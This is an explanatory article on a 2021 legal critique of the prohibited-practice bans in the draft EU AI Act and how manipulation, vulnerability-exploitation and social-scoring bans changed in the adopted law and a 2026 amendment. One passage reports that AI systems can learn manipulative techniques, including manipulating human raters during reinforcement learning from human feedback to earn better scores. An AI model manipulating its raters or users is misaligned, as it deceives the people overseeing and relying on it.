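# Zuiderveen Borgesius and Veale's critique of the prohibited practices in the draft EU AI Act

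## The 2021 draft, the paper and the law that followed

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a European Union regulation on developing, selling and using AI systems. It imposes few or no duties on most systems, sets detailed requirements for some, and bans a short list of practices in Article 5. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law on 21 April 2021. That July, two law scholars, Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, published a close reading of the draft AI Act, in which they doubted that several of its bans would change much.

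Veale is Professor of Technology Law and Policy at University College London and holds a doctorate in the governance of machine learning, according to the University of Toronto staff profile *Michael Veale*. Zuiderveen Borgesius has been Professor of ICT and law at Radboud University in Nijmegen since 2019 and works on privacy, data protection and discrimination, according to Radboud University's *Prof. F.J. Zuiderveen Borgesius (Frederik)*.

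Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius published *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* in *Computer Law Review International* 22(4) in 2021. They wanted to put the proposal in context, criticise it, and open the debate to people who knew their own field but might find the text arcane. They thought it sensible to have different rules for different levels of risk, and they counted the introduction of prohibitions among the draft's good points. But they also found that some provisions had surprising legal implications and others might largely fail to achieve their stated goals. Paragraphs 6 to 32 of the article's 110 cover the bans, which made up Title II of the draft.

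### How a market law came to contain bans

Only the Commission can propose EU legislation. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then amend the proposal, and both must adopt it. They negotiate much of the compromise with the Commission in informal talks known as trilogues. The April 2021 text was the Commission's proposal, so all of it could still change when Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote about it.

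The EU may legislate only where its treaties give it the power. For nearly all of the AI Act, that power comes from Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU align national laws so that the internal market works better. According to a recital (one of the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law) in the text from the Council of the European Union, diverging national rules could fragment the market and leave companies unsure of the law, so the same obligations should apply throughout the EU, at a high level of protection.

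Bans fit this logic too. If one country forbids a product and its neighbour allows it, the product cannot move freely between them. An EU-wide ban removes that obstacle, as an EU-wide permission would. The Tobacco Products Directive of 2014, for example, also rests on Article 114 and bans cigarettes with flavours such as fruit or vanilla.

The draft also had a political origin. In 2019, shortly before becoming President of the Commission, Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI, and the Draft AI Act cites that promise as its origin. Smuha (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, describes two resulting aims: to keep a harmonised and competitive single market for AI, and to show a commitment to protecting core EU values against the technology's harms.

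Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the combination awkward. Much of the draft's wording came from a 2008 decision on product safety, part of the regime that covers lifts and toys. Under that regime, manufacturers check their own products against legal requirements, attach the CE mark and may then sell them throughout the EU. With medicines, by contrast, a public authority assesses each product before it goes on sale. Only the draft's rules for high-risk systems really followed the product model. Yet the Commission gave the job of policing the bans to the market surveillance authorities, which enforce product law.

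One ban, on police use of biometric identification, rests instead on Article 16 of the treaty, which concerns data protection. This is because the ban restricts how the police process personal data. The European Parliament's *De wet op de artificiële intelligentie* (2024), the Dutch version of its resolution approving the law, cites both articles.

The vocabulary of Article 5 comes from product law too, and it determines who answers for a banned practice:

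- A **provider** develops an AI system, or has somebody else develop it, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name.
- A **deployer** uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity. The 2021 draft said "user", which could confuse: the user of a system that scores benefit claimants is the benefits office, never the claimant.
- **Placing on the market** means making a system available on the EU market for the first time.
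- **Putting into service** means supplying a system for its first use, whether to a deployer or for the provider's own purposes. A company that builds a hiring tool for itself is thus provider and deployer at once, though it sells nothing.
- A **high-risk system** is lawful but must meet detailed requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight.

Under the draft, a system could be high-risk because it was a product that EU safety law already covered, or a safety component of one. It could also be high-risk because its purpose was listed in an annex, which had eight headings, including employment, education, law enforcement and migration. A practice that escaped a ban could therefore fall into the high-risk tier or face hardly any rules.

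### The dispute over red lines

Banning any AI practice was controversial well before the draft appeared. Campaigners and policymakers speak of "red lines", which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* defines as "specific boundaries that AI systems must not cross". In 2018 the Commission created the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of outsiders, to advise it on its AI strategy. Members soon described pressure from industry, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that this pressure led the group to drop the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from its recommendations. Their source is "Ethics Washing Made in Europe", an April 2019 newspaper article by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who was a member of the group. They add that two-thirds of the members represented industry.

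This account comes from a dissatisfied insider. Although the phrase was removed, the group kept at least one of the red lines. According to a footnote in the article, it still recommended a ban on "mass scale scoring" of people's moral personality or ethical integrity.

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a policy document. The commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* describes it as a blueprint of what a future AI regulation could look like. An earlier version, which had leaked, contained a moratorium on facial recognition, but the Commission removed it before publication.

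Fourteen months later the Commission did propose bans. The draft's Article 5 had four:

- AI systems that use subliminal techniques to distort a person's behaviour in a harmful way;
- AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a group, due to age or disability, to distort behaviour in a harmful way;
- social scoring by public authorities or on their behalf, meaning the rating of people on their behaviour or characteristics, with bad treatment as a result;
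- real-time remote biometric identification by the police in publicly accessible spaces, meaning the live matching of faces or other bodily features against a database.

The ban on police biometrics had exceptions for certain purposes, subject to independent authorisation. It covered only the use of such systems, while the other bans also covered placing systems on the market and putting them into service.

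Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that the prohibitions "range through the fantastical, the legitimising, and the ambiguous". They did not say which adjective described which prohibition, but "fantastical" probably refers to the ban on manipulation, since they had called the Commission's own examples of it close to fantastical. "Legitimising" probably refers to the biometric rule, because they had noted the complaint that it would legitimise mass surveillance. That leaves "ambiguous" for social scoring, although they found ambiguity in the other bans as well.

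The law professor Margot Kaminski reviewed the article in October 2021 for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend recent work. She called it "helpful and evenhanded" and recommended it particularly to American readers. She thought one of its main lessons was that neither the bans nor the high-risk rules were as robust as they first appeared. Her example was the biometric ban, which looked like what some scholars had called for but had ample exceptions. Kaminski was already familiar with the project, since the authors thank her for convening a workshop.

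Kaminski's one regret concerned the draft's failure to give people affected by AI systems a right to complain. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had treated this mainly as bad regulatory design, because it left nobody to make a passive regulator act. Kaminski, who read the draft with EU data protection law and its individual rights in mind, found the omission "more shocking" than that.

In a later critique of the Act, Clarke lists the article among the "particularly critical works" in the legal literature. Both that description and "evenhanded" are fair, because the authors gave the draft credit for its tiers of risk and its public database but found little to praise in the Commission's wording of the bans.

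### From four bans to ten

The Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023. They disagreed on many points, including the law's scope and enforcement, but reached a political agreement in December 2023. Parliament voted for the agreed text on 13 March 2024. The regulation is dated 13 June 2024 and was published on 12 July 2024, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions began to apply in stages.

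The bans in Article 5 were the first to apply, from 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The rules on fines followed on 2 August 2025, so the bans were binding for six months before the Act's own fines applied. The maximum fine is now €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The 2021 draft had proposed €30 million or 6%.

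The list had grown from four bans to eight by the time the Act was adopted. In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the 2026 amendment) increased it to ten.

| Banned practice | In the 2021 draft? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation and deception | Yes | 2 February 2025 |
| Harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities | Yes | 2 February 2025 |
| Social scoring | Yes | 2 February 2025 |
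| Predicting that a person will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or personality traits | No | 2 February 2025 |
| Untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases | No | 2 February 2025 |
| Emotion recognition in workplaces and education | No | 2 February 2025 |
| Biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics | No | 2 February 2025 |
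| Real-time remote biometric identification by the police in publicly accessible spaces | Yes | 2 February 2025 |
| Generating or manipulating intimate material of a person without consent | No | 2 December 2026 |
| Generating or manipulating child sexual abuse material | No | 2 December 2026 |

Several of the practices banned in 2024 were already in the 2021 draft, but in a less strict category. Crime prediction is the clearest example. The Commission had proposed allowing the police to use AI to assess a person's risk of offending, and classified this as a high-risk use. The adopted law forbids such assessments if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits. The police may still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

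The two newest bans came about in a less orderly way. The AI Act requires the Commission to review the list of prohibited practices regularly. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, reported that the Commission had missed its first deadline, in August 2025. He also reported that the Commission had told Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, in a letter that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. The review arrived on 20 May 2026 as the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). According to Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, its main finding was that the list needed no amendment yet.

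Legislators amended it anyway, adding the new prohibitions to a package they were already negotiating to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its deadlines. Parliament gave its final approval in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cite the widespread use of AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

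The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives a total of nine prohibitions because it treats the 2026 additions as one. But the amendment inserts two separate points into Article 5, and a law firm's summary, Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), also describes two new prohibitions.

The Commission's Guidelines on Article 5 explain what the bans mean in practice, with legal explanations and worked examples. The Commission released them on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. It had approved the text by then but not formally adopted it, according to LexisNexis' *Commission issues Guidelines on prohibited AI practices under AI Act*. The Commission formally adopted the guidelines on 29 July 2025.

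The Guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the notice that accompanied them, reserves authoritative interpretation for the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Guidelines give companies good evidence of how the Commission reads Article 5, but a court may disagree. So far there are only draft guidelines for the 2026 bans. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026), a press release of 2 December, invites comments on the draft until 8 January 2027.

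## The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities

The first two bans in the draft AI Act concerned systems that change how people behave. Under point (a), the manipulation ban, three things had to be true:

- the system deployed "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness";
- it did so "in order to materially distort a person's behaviour";
- this caused, or was likely to cause, physical or psychological harm to that person or somebody else.

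Point (b), the vulnerability ban, had the same structure as the manipulation ban, but it replaced the requirement of subliminal techniques with a requirement that the system exploit the vulnerabilities of a specific group "due to their age, physical or mental disability". In both bans, material distortion means influence strong enough to undermine a person's free and informed choice.

In a talk in May 2021, Gabriele Mazzini, a Commission official, gave an example for each ban. For manipulation, he described an inaudible sound in truck drivers' cabins that pushes them to drive for longer than is healthy and safe, with AI finding the most effective frequency. For exploiting vulnerabilities, he described a doll with a voice assistant that encourages a child to try increasingly dangerous challenges as if they were a game. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius likened the truck example to a cross-over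 between the television series *Black Mirror* and the Working Time Directive, the EU law on working hours. Mazzini could have picked any example, so his choice of an inaudible sound suggests that ordinary cases were hard to find.

They then compared the draft with a definition from a 2021 doctoral thesis by Marijn Sax at the University of Amsterdam. On this definition, manipulation has four necessary conditions: the manipulator acts intentionally and covertly, exploits some vulnerability in the broad sense, and uses the other person's decision-making to further the manipulator's own ends. Both bans in the draft required intent and covered only certain vulnerabilities, and the manipulation ban also required covertness. The draft did not require that manipulators further their own ends, but it did require harm. An app that secretly steers people into spending every evening on it, for its owner's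 profit, is manipulative by Sax's definition, but the draft would not have banned it unless physical or psychological harm was at least likely.

### What the legislators changed

The adopted wording, reproduced in full in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, differs from the draft in nearly every element. The manipulation ban now also covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The vulnerability ban also protects people vulnerable because of "a specific social or economic situation". Both now apply where a system has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. The harm no longer has to be physical or psychological, but it must be "significant".

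The Future of Privacy Forum credits the European Parliament's amendments with adding manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups, and social or economic situation. Parliament's summary of its June 2023 position, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, also mentions the wider range of techniques and the reference to groups. But the Council of the EU's compromise text from six months earlier (2022) already had the "effect" wording and the reference to social or economic situation, so the governments deserve some of the credit.

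Parliament's version also had the higher threshold. Its vulnerability ban, as quoted in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), applied only to "significant" harm, but the harm could be of any kind. It also protected people on the basis of their "known or predicted personality traits", a term that appeared several times in the amendments but was never defined. The final vulnerability ban omits this term.

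### The harm requirement

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius directed most of their criticism at the harm requirement. They argued that harm can build up without any single event being serious enough to cross a threshold, which makes it hard to prove. They had in mind services that personalise heavily or maximise the time people spend on them, particularly those used by children. They compared the draft unfavourably with the law on intimate partner violence, which increasingly considers the whole pattern of a relationship as well as separate assaults.

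The final law largely meets this objection. Recital 29 includes harms "that may be accumulated over time". Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), cumulative effects are one factor in judging whether harm is significant, and short-lived effects may count if they recur often. One example is a game that studies each child's behaviour and gives unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. Another is a companion app that makes users so emotionally dependent that some may become suicidal.

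The word "significant", by contrast, narrows the bans. On a literal reading of the 2021 draft, any physical harm was enough, so a doll designed to coax children into games that left them bruised would have been illegal. The European Commission now gives bruises as an example of harm that is normally too minor to count, although it would judge harm to children more strictly. It also says the ban does not cover a music service that infers listeners' emotions to choose songs, as long as the service does not cause depression or anxiety. The Commission favours a narrow reading of all the bans, because violations of them interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines.

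Zuiderveen Borgesius and Veale also objected that the draft counted harm to individuals but not to a collective. The manipulation ban now expressly mentions significant harm to a "group of persons". The vulnerability ban does not, but recital 29 refers to groups in connection with both bans, and the European Commission reads the two consistently. The Commission would consider wider effects, such as social polarisation or the financial exclusion of poor communities, but says that the effects on individuals must be material and significant in every case. A system that makes millions of people slightly worse informed before an election could do great damage to society without significantly harming any single voter. That looks like the kind of collective harm Zuiderveen Borgesius and Veale meant, but on the Commission's reading such a system probably remains lawful under these two bans.

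The draft also left a gap around harm that comes from a system's users. Under one of its recitals, intent could not be presumed where the distortion resulted from factors external to the system and outside the control of the provider or user. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius read this as excluding, for instance, discriminatory ratings and recommendations on dating apps and online marketplaces, where users' prejudices combine with the workings of the system.

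The sentence on external factors remains in recital 29, although the bans no longer require intent. Legislators narrowed it by describing these factors as ones that "may not be reasonably foreseeable". The European Commission treats this as a question of causation, and gives the example of a person who becomes depressed because of events in their private life that the provider could not know about. A dating company can easily foresee that some of its users will be prejudiced, so it would now find this exclusion harder to rely on. It might still escape the bans, because a low rating can harm the person who receives it without any manipulation or exploitation of a listed vulnerability.

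The authors suggested a "reasonable person" requirement as an alternative to a harm test. Their model was Canada's private-sector privacy law, which allows an organisation to handle personal data only if a reasonable person would find its purpose appropriate in the situation. The Canadian regulator calls the result "no-go zones". Under such a test, an authority could object to a manipulative system's purpose without first showing how badly it hurt someone. The test would give companies less certainty, which matters more when the fines are so high. EU legislators kept the harm test. They added the word "reasonably" before "likely", but it applies to the probability of harm rather than the acceptability of the purpose.

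### Sellers who deny intent

Consumer law mainly concerns how a trader behaves, whereas the draft also banned the sale of manipulative systems. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted that this ban would work. A recital described the banned systems as "intended" to distort behaviour, and few vendors would admit to that. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius gave the example of companies that sell stalkerware, software for secretly monitoring somebody's phone, as a tool for parents to keep track of their children. A vendor could also sell a general-purpose system and leave the buyer to reconfigure it. Companies were already increasingly renting out AI as an online service for customers to adapt.

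The change from "in order to" to "the objective, or the effect" removes much of the vendor's defence. According to the European Commission, intent is now sufficient but not necessary, and under recital 29 the significant harm need not be intended either. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot built to promote healthy living. If the chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes some of them into excessive exercise without rest or water, and the provider has not taken suitable precautions, the ban applies regardless of the provider's intent.

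The Commission accepts that a system can manipulate people without any human intending it. A system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data. It may also learn them during reinforcement learning from human feedback. This training method rewards a model for answers people rate highly, and manipulating the raters can earn a better score.

The manipulation ban in the final text covers "purposefully" manipulative techniques, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that does not require a purpose. The European Commission interprets the ban to include techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. It excludes incidental manipulation, but only if the provider has taken appropriate measures against likely significant harm. This reading is sensible, but it does not bind courts, and companies' lawyers will surely argue for a narrower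 one.

On reconfigurable systems, the Commission says that the bans apply to general-purpose AI as much as to single-purpose systems. A provider must not market a system that is reasonably likely to behave, or to be used directly, in a prohibited way. It should build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse where feasible and proportionate, and exclude prohibited uses in its contracts. Deployers must not bypass the safeguards. If the Commission's reading is correct, a vendor can therefore no longer defend itself by arguing that it sold a neutral tool.

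The authors raised a related problem that the final law resolves less well. One company's system may classify people, for instance by their emotions, and a different company may use the classification to harm them. They asked how the ban should apply, and to whom. The European Commission's closest answer is in its discussion of general-purpose emotion recognition, under the separate ban on using emotion recognition at work and in education. The provider may not know where its customers will use the system, so it can exclude prohibited uses in its terms and act when it learns of misuse. The same approach could work for manipulation. But Article 5 bans a system that itself deploys manipulative techniques or exploits vulnerabilities. It is doubtful whether software that only labels people as anxious or impulsive does either, so the ban is easier to apply to the company that acts on the labels.

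### How much the bans add to consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an EU consumer law from 2005, already prohibited unfair practices if they materially distorted an average consumer's economic behaviour or were likely to do so. If a practice foreseeably affects a group that is vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, the test is its effect on the average member of that group. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that the draft bans added little to these rules. The bans also covered decisions unrelated to buying and selling, but the harm requirement limited the value of this extension.

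The European Commission sees the AI Act and consumer law as complementary. It says the AI Act protects everyone, in settings well beyond commerce, and covers more than economic harm. The Act can therefore protect workers and voters who are not customers. This is the best argument for the bans, and it is stronger than it was in 2021 because the bans now cover a wider range of techniques and harms. But the Commission also acknowledges that consumer law does not require significant harm. When a company manipulates its customers, an authority will therefore often find it easier to prove a breach of consumer law.

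The Commission also borrows from consumer law in saying that authorities should normally judge whether a system materially distorts behaviour by its effect on an average member of the targeted group. If the manipulation is too personalised for an average to mean much, they may consider particular individuals instead. They do not need to show that the system has already distorted behaviour, only that it can.

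The European Commission associates lawful persuasion, as distinct from manipulation, with openness, accurate information and respect for a person's ability to choose. A system that recommends products through transparent algorithms and gives users control is persuading them, but one that secretly infers their emotions to offer higher prices when they are most likely to buy is manipulating them. Even subliminal techniques are acceptable in a language-learning program if the user gives free and informed consent.

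The Commission considers a practice more likely to be lawful persuasion if it complies with data protection and consumer law. Recital 29 similarly protects "common and legitimate commercial practices", such as advertising, that comply with the applicable law. This gives some support to Zuiderveen Borgesius and Veale's argument, because if obeying the existing rules is good evidence that a company has not broken the new ones, then in commercial settings the new bans will mostly catch conduct that was already illegal.

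The Future of Privacy Forum thinks that covering the mere effect of a system increases protection, but that the bans still have a high threshold with some highly subjective elements. It considers "significant harm" narrower than the "significant effect" that triggers the EU's data protection rules on automated decisions. For example, profiling voters for political advertising could affect them significantly without significantly harming them.

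### Predatory loans under both texts

Suppose a lender uses an algorithm to choose who sees its advertisements for very expensive loans. The algorithm finds that people in severe debt respond best, especially after missing a payment, and concentrates the advertisements on them at those moments. Many take out loans they would otherwise have refused, and their debts grow.

The manipulation ban in the 2021 draft would not have applied, because the advertisements are visible and contain nothing subliminal. The vulnerability ban fits better, and the analysis below considers each of its elements.

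| Element of point (b) | 2021 draft | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Fails: debt is neither age nor disability | Probably met: severe debt can be a specific economic situation |
| Material distortion | Met only if somebody aimed to distort behaviour | Met if the advertisements have that effect |
| Harm | Financial loss does not count; psychological harm could | Financial loss counts if it is significant |

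The European Commission says that the protected situations are usually stable and long-term, but that over-indebtedness "may also be covered". It excludes loneliness and personal grievances because anyone can experience them, although exploiting them might breach the manipulation ban. It gives a similar example of an algorithm that directs advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in a dire financial situation. By contrast, a bank may use a client's economic situation to assess a mortgage if it obeys the relevant laws and designs the system to protect and support vulnerable people.

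The lender's best remaining defence is that it never chose to target people in debt. According to the Commission, a system that inadvertently disadvantages poor people because of biased training data does not automatically exploit their vulnerability. This changes if the provider or deployer knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause significant harm, but does nothing to correct it. A company's knowledge can therefore still matter for exploitation, even though intent no longer matters for the distortion of behaviour. A lender that checked which customers its algorithm was finding would be in a weaker position than one that never checked, unless it corrected the problem. Authorities could reply that the algorithm selected people in debt because advertising to them was profitable, not because the data happened to be biased.

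### The 2026 bans on sexual material

The manipulation and vulnerability bans apply only if a system distorts somebody's behaviour. A fake nude image can harm the person it depicts without influencing what they do. The Commission had already mentioned the generation of child sexual abuse material in its Guidelines as an example of serious harm to children, but the law had no specific ban on either kind of material.

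The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to Article 5. Article 5(1)(ba) covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. It does not cover cartoonish depictions, or edits to an existing intimate image, such as altering the background, that neither make it more revealing nor change the nature of the sexual activity. Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material, except where national law recognises a right to produce it. That exception can include police investigations and tests of whether an AI system complies with the ban.

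Neither ban requires proof of harm in the individual case, since the legislators regarded the material itself as abusive. Article 5(1a) then sets separate conditions for providers and deployers, a division that Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, also follows in her explanation of the rules. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system in either of two situations:

- producing such material is the system's intended purpose;
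- the system makes such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The safeguards can include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse requests, filtering its output and responding to reports of misuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to produce the material, so accidental generation does not break it.

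Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote five years before these bans, but Article 5(1a) fits the kind of seller they described. A company can market an app that undresses people as a photo editor, much as stalkerware companies market their products to parents. If the app readily produces such images and has no adequate safeguards, calling it a photo editor does not exempt the company. The case is harder when a buyer has to retrain or substantially alter a model before it will produce the images. The original provider may then escape the ban, because a foreseeable outcome counts only if it does not require significant technical modification. The ban still applies to the buyer as a deployer if they use the altered model for that purpose.

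In its Guidelines, the Commission already expects providers to guard against foreseeable misuse of their systems for manipulation. The new paragraph creates a similar duty for sexual material, but puts it in the law itself. A provider accused of selling a manipulative system could therefore argue that legislators would have written such a duty into the older bans too if they had wanted it there.

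## The ban on social scoring

The third ban in the draft AI Act concerned systems that rate people. Under point (c), a social score was illegal if it met three conditions:

- a public authority used the system, or somebody else did so on its behalf;
- the system evaluated or classified people's "trustworthiness";
- the score led to bad treatment of a person or group.

For the ban to apply, the scoring had to lead to detrimental treatment that was unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour, or that took place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. Treatment in an unrelated context met this condition even if it was justified and proportionate.

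In *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, Genicot (2025) traces the ban to China's Social Credit System, a project announced in 2014 to rate citizens on their good behaviour. He says China is far from having fully implemented it. European authorities also score people, for example to detect benefit fraud or find children at risk of abuse. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius wanted to know which of these scores the draft would forbid.

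### Four doubts about the draft

The draft did not define trustworthiness. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius took a definition from political science, under which people are trustworthy if they will not let others down through bad faith or incompetence. Bad faith here includes carelessness and disregard for promises. Under this definition, the ban could cover many scores, because a fraud-risk score estimates honesty and a hiring score estimates competence.

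The rule on unrelated contexts appeared designed to spare reputation systems, but Zuiderveen Borgesius and Veale expected it to be hard to apply. Welfare offices commonly combine their own records with commercial data. One such dataset, Experian's Mosaic, describes the demographic, socio-economic and behavioural characteristics of each adult and household. On a narrow view of context, a welfare score could use only data about people's dealings with public authorities. On a wider view, credit card records and welfare payments share a context, because both involve flows of money. The draft left clarification to a new European Artificial Intelligence Board, which could only give advice.

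Some companies sell automated background checks that score job applicants' social media activity. Zuiderveen Borgesius and Veale thought the ban would probably apply if a public employer used one to an applicant's detriment, since the posts came from an unrelated context. They were less sure about a ranking of freelancers that LinkedIn offers to everybody, and asked whether LinkedIn would also be liable for supplying the ranking if a public body used it to judge trustworthiness.

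Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also feared that the words "leading to" would leave nobody clearly liable. A seller would blame any bad outcome on the authority that used its system, and the authority would reply that the score had never fully determined its decision. The wording gave each of them an easy defence, like that of sellers who deny any intent to manipulate.

Finally, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Veale saw no clear reason to limit the ban to the public sector. Private companies control delivery, telecommunications and transport, and exclusion from these services can hurt a person as badly as exclusion from a state service. They concluded that legislators had work to do "to make this provision clearly applicable to anything".

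### Private scoring comes under the ban

The adopted Article 5(1)(c) applies to AI systems that evaluate or classify people "over a certain period of time", based on their social behaviour or their "known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics". It drops the draft's references to public authorities and trustworthiness but keeps the words "leading to" and the two kinds of bad treatment.

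According to Genicot, the idea that the ban should cover private bodies came from the EU's data protection authorities. They published their opinion on the draft in June 2021, shortly before Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's article appeared. Slovenia, which then held the Council's presidency, adopted the idea in its compromise text of 29 November (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2021). European Business Review reported that Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, included it in their compromise amendments of February 2023.

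It is harder to say who wanted to remove "trustworthiness". Slovenia did not list the removal among its main changes, and Genicot counts the extension to private bodies as the only major amendment to the ban.

Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* suggests that the Council may have extended the ban to private companies in response to "many commentators" who found the proposal too soft on them. That description fits Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, among many others. Holistic AI's *EU AI Act*, a software vendor's summary, gives the more practical reason that authorities could otherwise have avoided the ban by contracting out the scoring. This can explain only part of the change, because the draft already covered scoring on an authority's behalf. The European Commission's Guidelines come closer to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's own argument, saying that private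 scoring can have similarly harmful consequences.

The extension fully answers the objection about the public sector. Removing "trustworthiness" gets rid of an undefined term, but it also removes a limit on the definition. Genicot finds it hard to imagine any AI-based score of an individual that would fall outside the new definition. Even an ordinary credit score evaluates somebody on personal characteristics such as income and age. Whether a score is legal therefore depends almost entirely on its use.

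### How the Commission reads the remaining terms

According to the European Commission, "a certain period of time" suggests that the data must span a period, so a single rating based on data from one very specific context is not enough. Its example is a refugee camp where cameras and motion sensors record people over time and a system estimates who might try to abscond. The Commission also warns against reading the condition in a way that makes the ban easy to evade.

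The Commission reads "leading to" as requiring a plausible causal link between the score and the treatment. The score must play "a sufficiently important role" but need not be the only cause. One organisation can produce the score and another can act on it. The harm need not have happened yet if the system is intended to cause it or capable of doing so, which matters most for sellers. When an authority investigates, the provider and the deployer must each show, within their own responsibilities, that the practice is legitimate and justified.

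This weakens both excuses that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted. A provider cannot avoid the ban merely because the deployer made the decision, and a deployer cannot avoid it merely because an official also looked at the file. But a deployer can still argue that the score played too small a role, and the Commission does not say how large a role is sufficient. It also does not explain where the provider's responsibilities end and the deployer's begin.

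The treatment can be unfavourable or detrimental, and one system can involve both. Unfavourable treatment means being treated less well than others, for instance by being singled out for a fraud inspection, and it requires no particular harm, whereas detrimental treatment does. Rewarding some people can also count as bad treatment of others, because giving some people priority for housing moves others back in the queue.

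To decide whether contexts are unrelated, the Commission asks whether the data have an apparent connection to the purpose of the score, and whether their use leads to generalised surveillance. To decide whether treatment is disproportionate, it weighs the severity of the consequences against the gravity of the behaviour. One of its examples is a municipality that withdraws benefits from residents whom a system rates as less trustworthy, partly because they returned library books late or did too little volunteering.

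The two tests are not always easy to tell apart, even for the Commission. In his 2021 talk, Mazzini also described a system for finding children at risk. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius reported that he considered it out of context if it relied on trivial parental "misbehaviour", such as missing a doctor's appointment. The Guidelines contain almost the same example, but there the objection is that taking children away from their families would be disproportionate.

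The employment examples are easier to resolve than they were in 2021. Social media checks by private companies can now breach the ban too, and years of posts would easily satisfy the condition about time. LinkedIn could no longer defend itself by arguing that it is a private company or that somebody else chose the freelancer. A better argument would be that work histories and client reviews are relevant to hiring freelancers, so the contexts are related.

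### A fraud score for household allowances

Suppose a municipality pays a household allowance and uses a machine-learning system to score recipients for fraud risk. Inspectors examine the people with the highest scores. At first the system uses only benefit records, such as past claims, declared income and earlier overpayments. The municipality later buys consumer data about recipients' shopping and lifestyles and adds it to the system.

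The first version would probably have been lawful under the draft. A public authority used it, and a fraud score plausibly measures trustworthiness, but the municipality used the data in the context they came from, and an inspection is a modest consequence. The adopted law leads to the same result. In a similar example about household allowances, the European Commission accepts that authorities may assess fraud risk with lawfully collected data relevant to allocating the benefit.

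Even if the score uses only benefit records, it may be unlawful. If the municipality stopped payments because of a high score, the treatment could be disproportionate. The Commission gives an example based on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In the example, a tax authority scores families on criteria such as low income and dual nationality, both of which an authority can find in its own files. It then stops the families' benefits and demands repayment, leaving many of them heavily in debt.

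With the consumer data added, the system's legality under the draft depended on whether one took the narrow or the wide view of context. The wording on this point has barely changed, but the Guidelines support the narrow view. The Commission's list of data with no apparent connection to benefit fraud includes having an internet connection, behaviour on social platforms and performance at work. Most shopping and lifestyle data seem similarly unconnected. The version with consumer data is probably illegal, because the score determines whom the inspectors examine and the inspections are unfavourable treatment.

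Credit card records are still a difficult case. Someone who spends far more than their declared income may be hiding earnings, so the records are relevant to fraud even though they come from shopping. In an example about tax inspections, the Commission treats property and cars as relevant data. The legal test is whether the contexts are unrelated, whereas the Commission mostly considers whether the data are relevant, and the two tests can give different results for card records.

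A developer could also argue that any data that improve the system's predictions are relevant. Genicot expects banks to defend unusual credit data this way. If courts accepted this argument, the rule on contexts would exclude very little, since developers rarely add data that predict nothing. The Commission's phrase "apparent connection" suggests that a statistical correlation is not enough.

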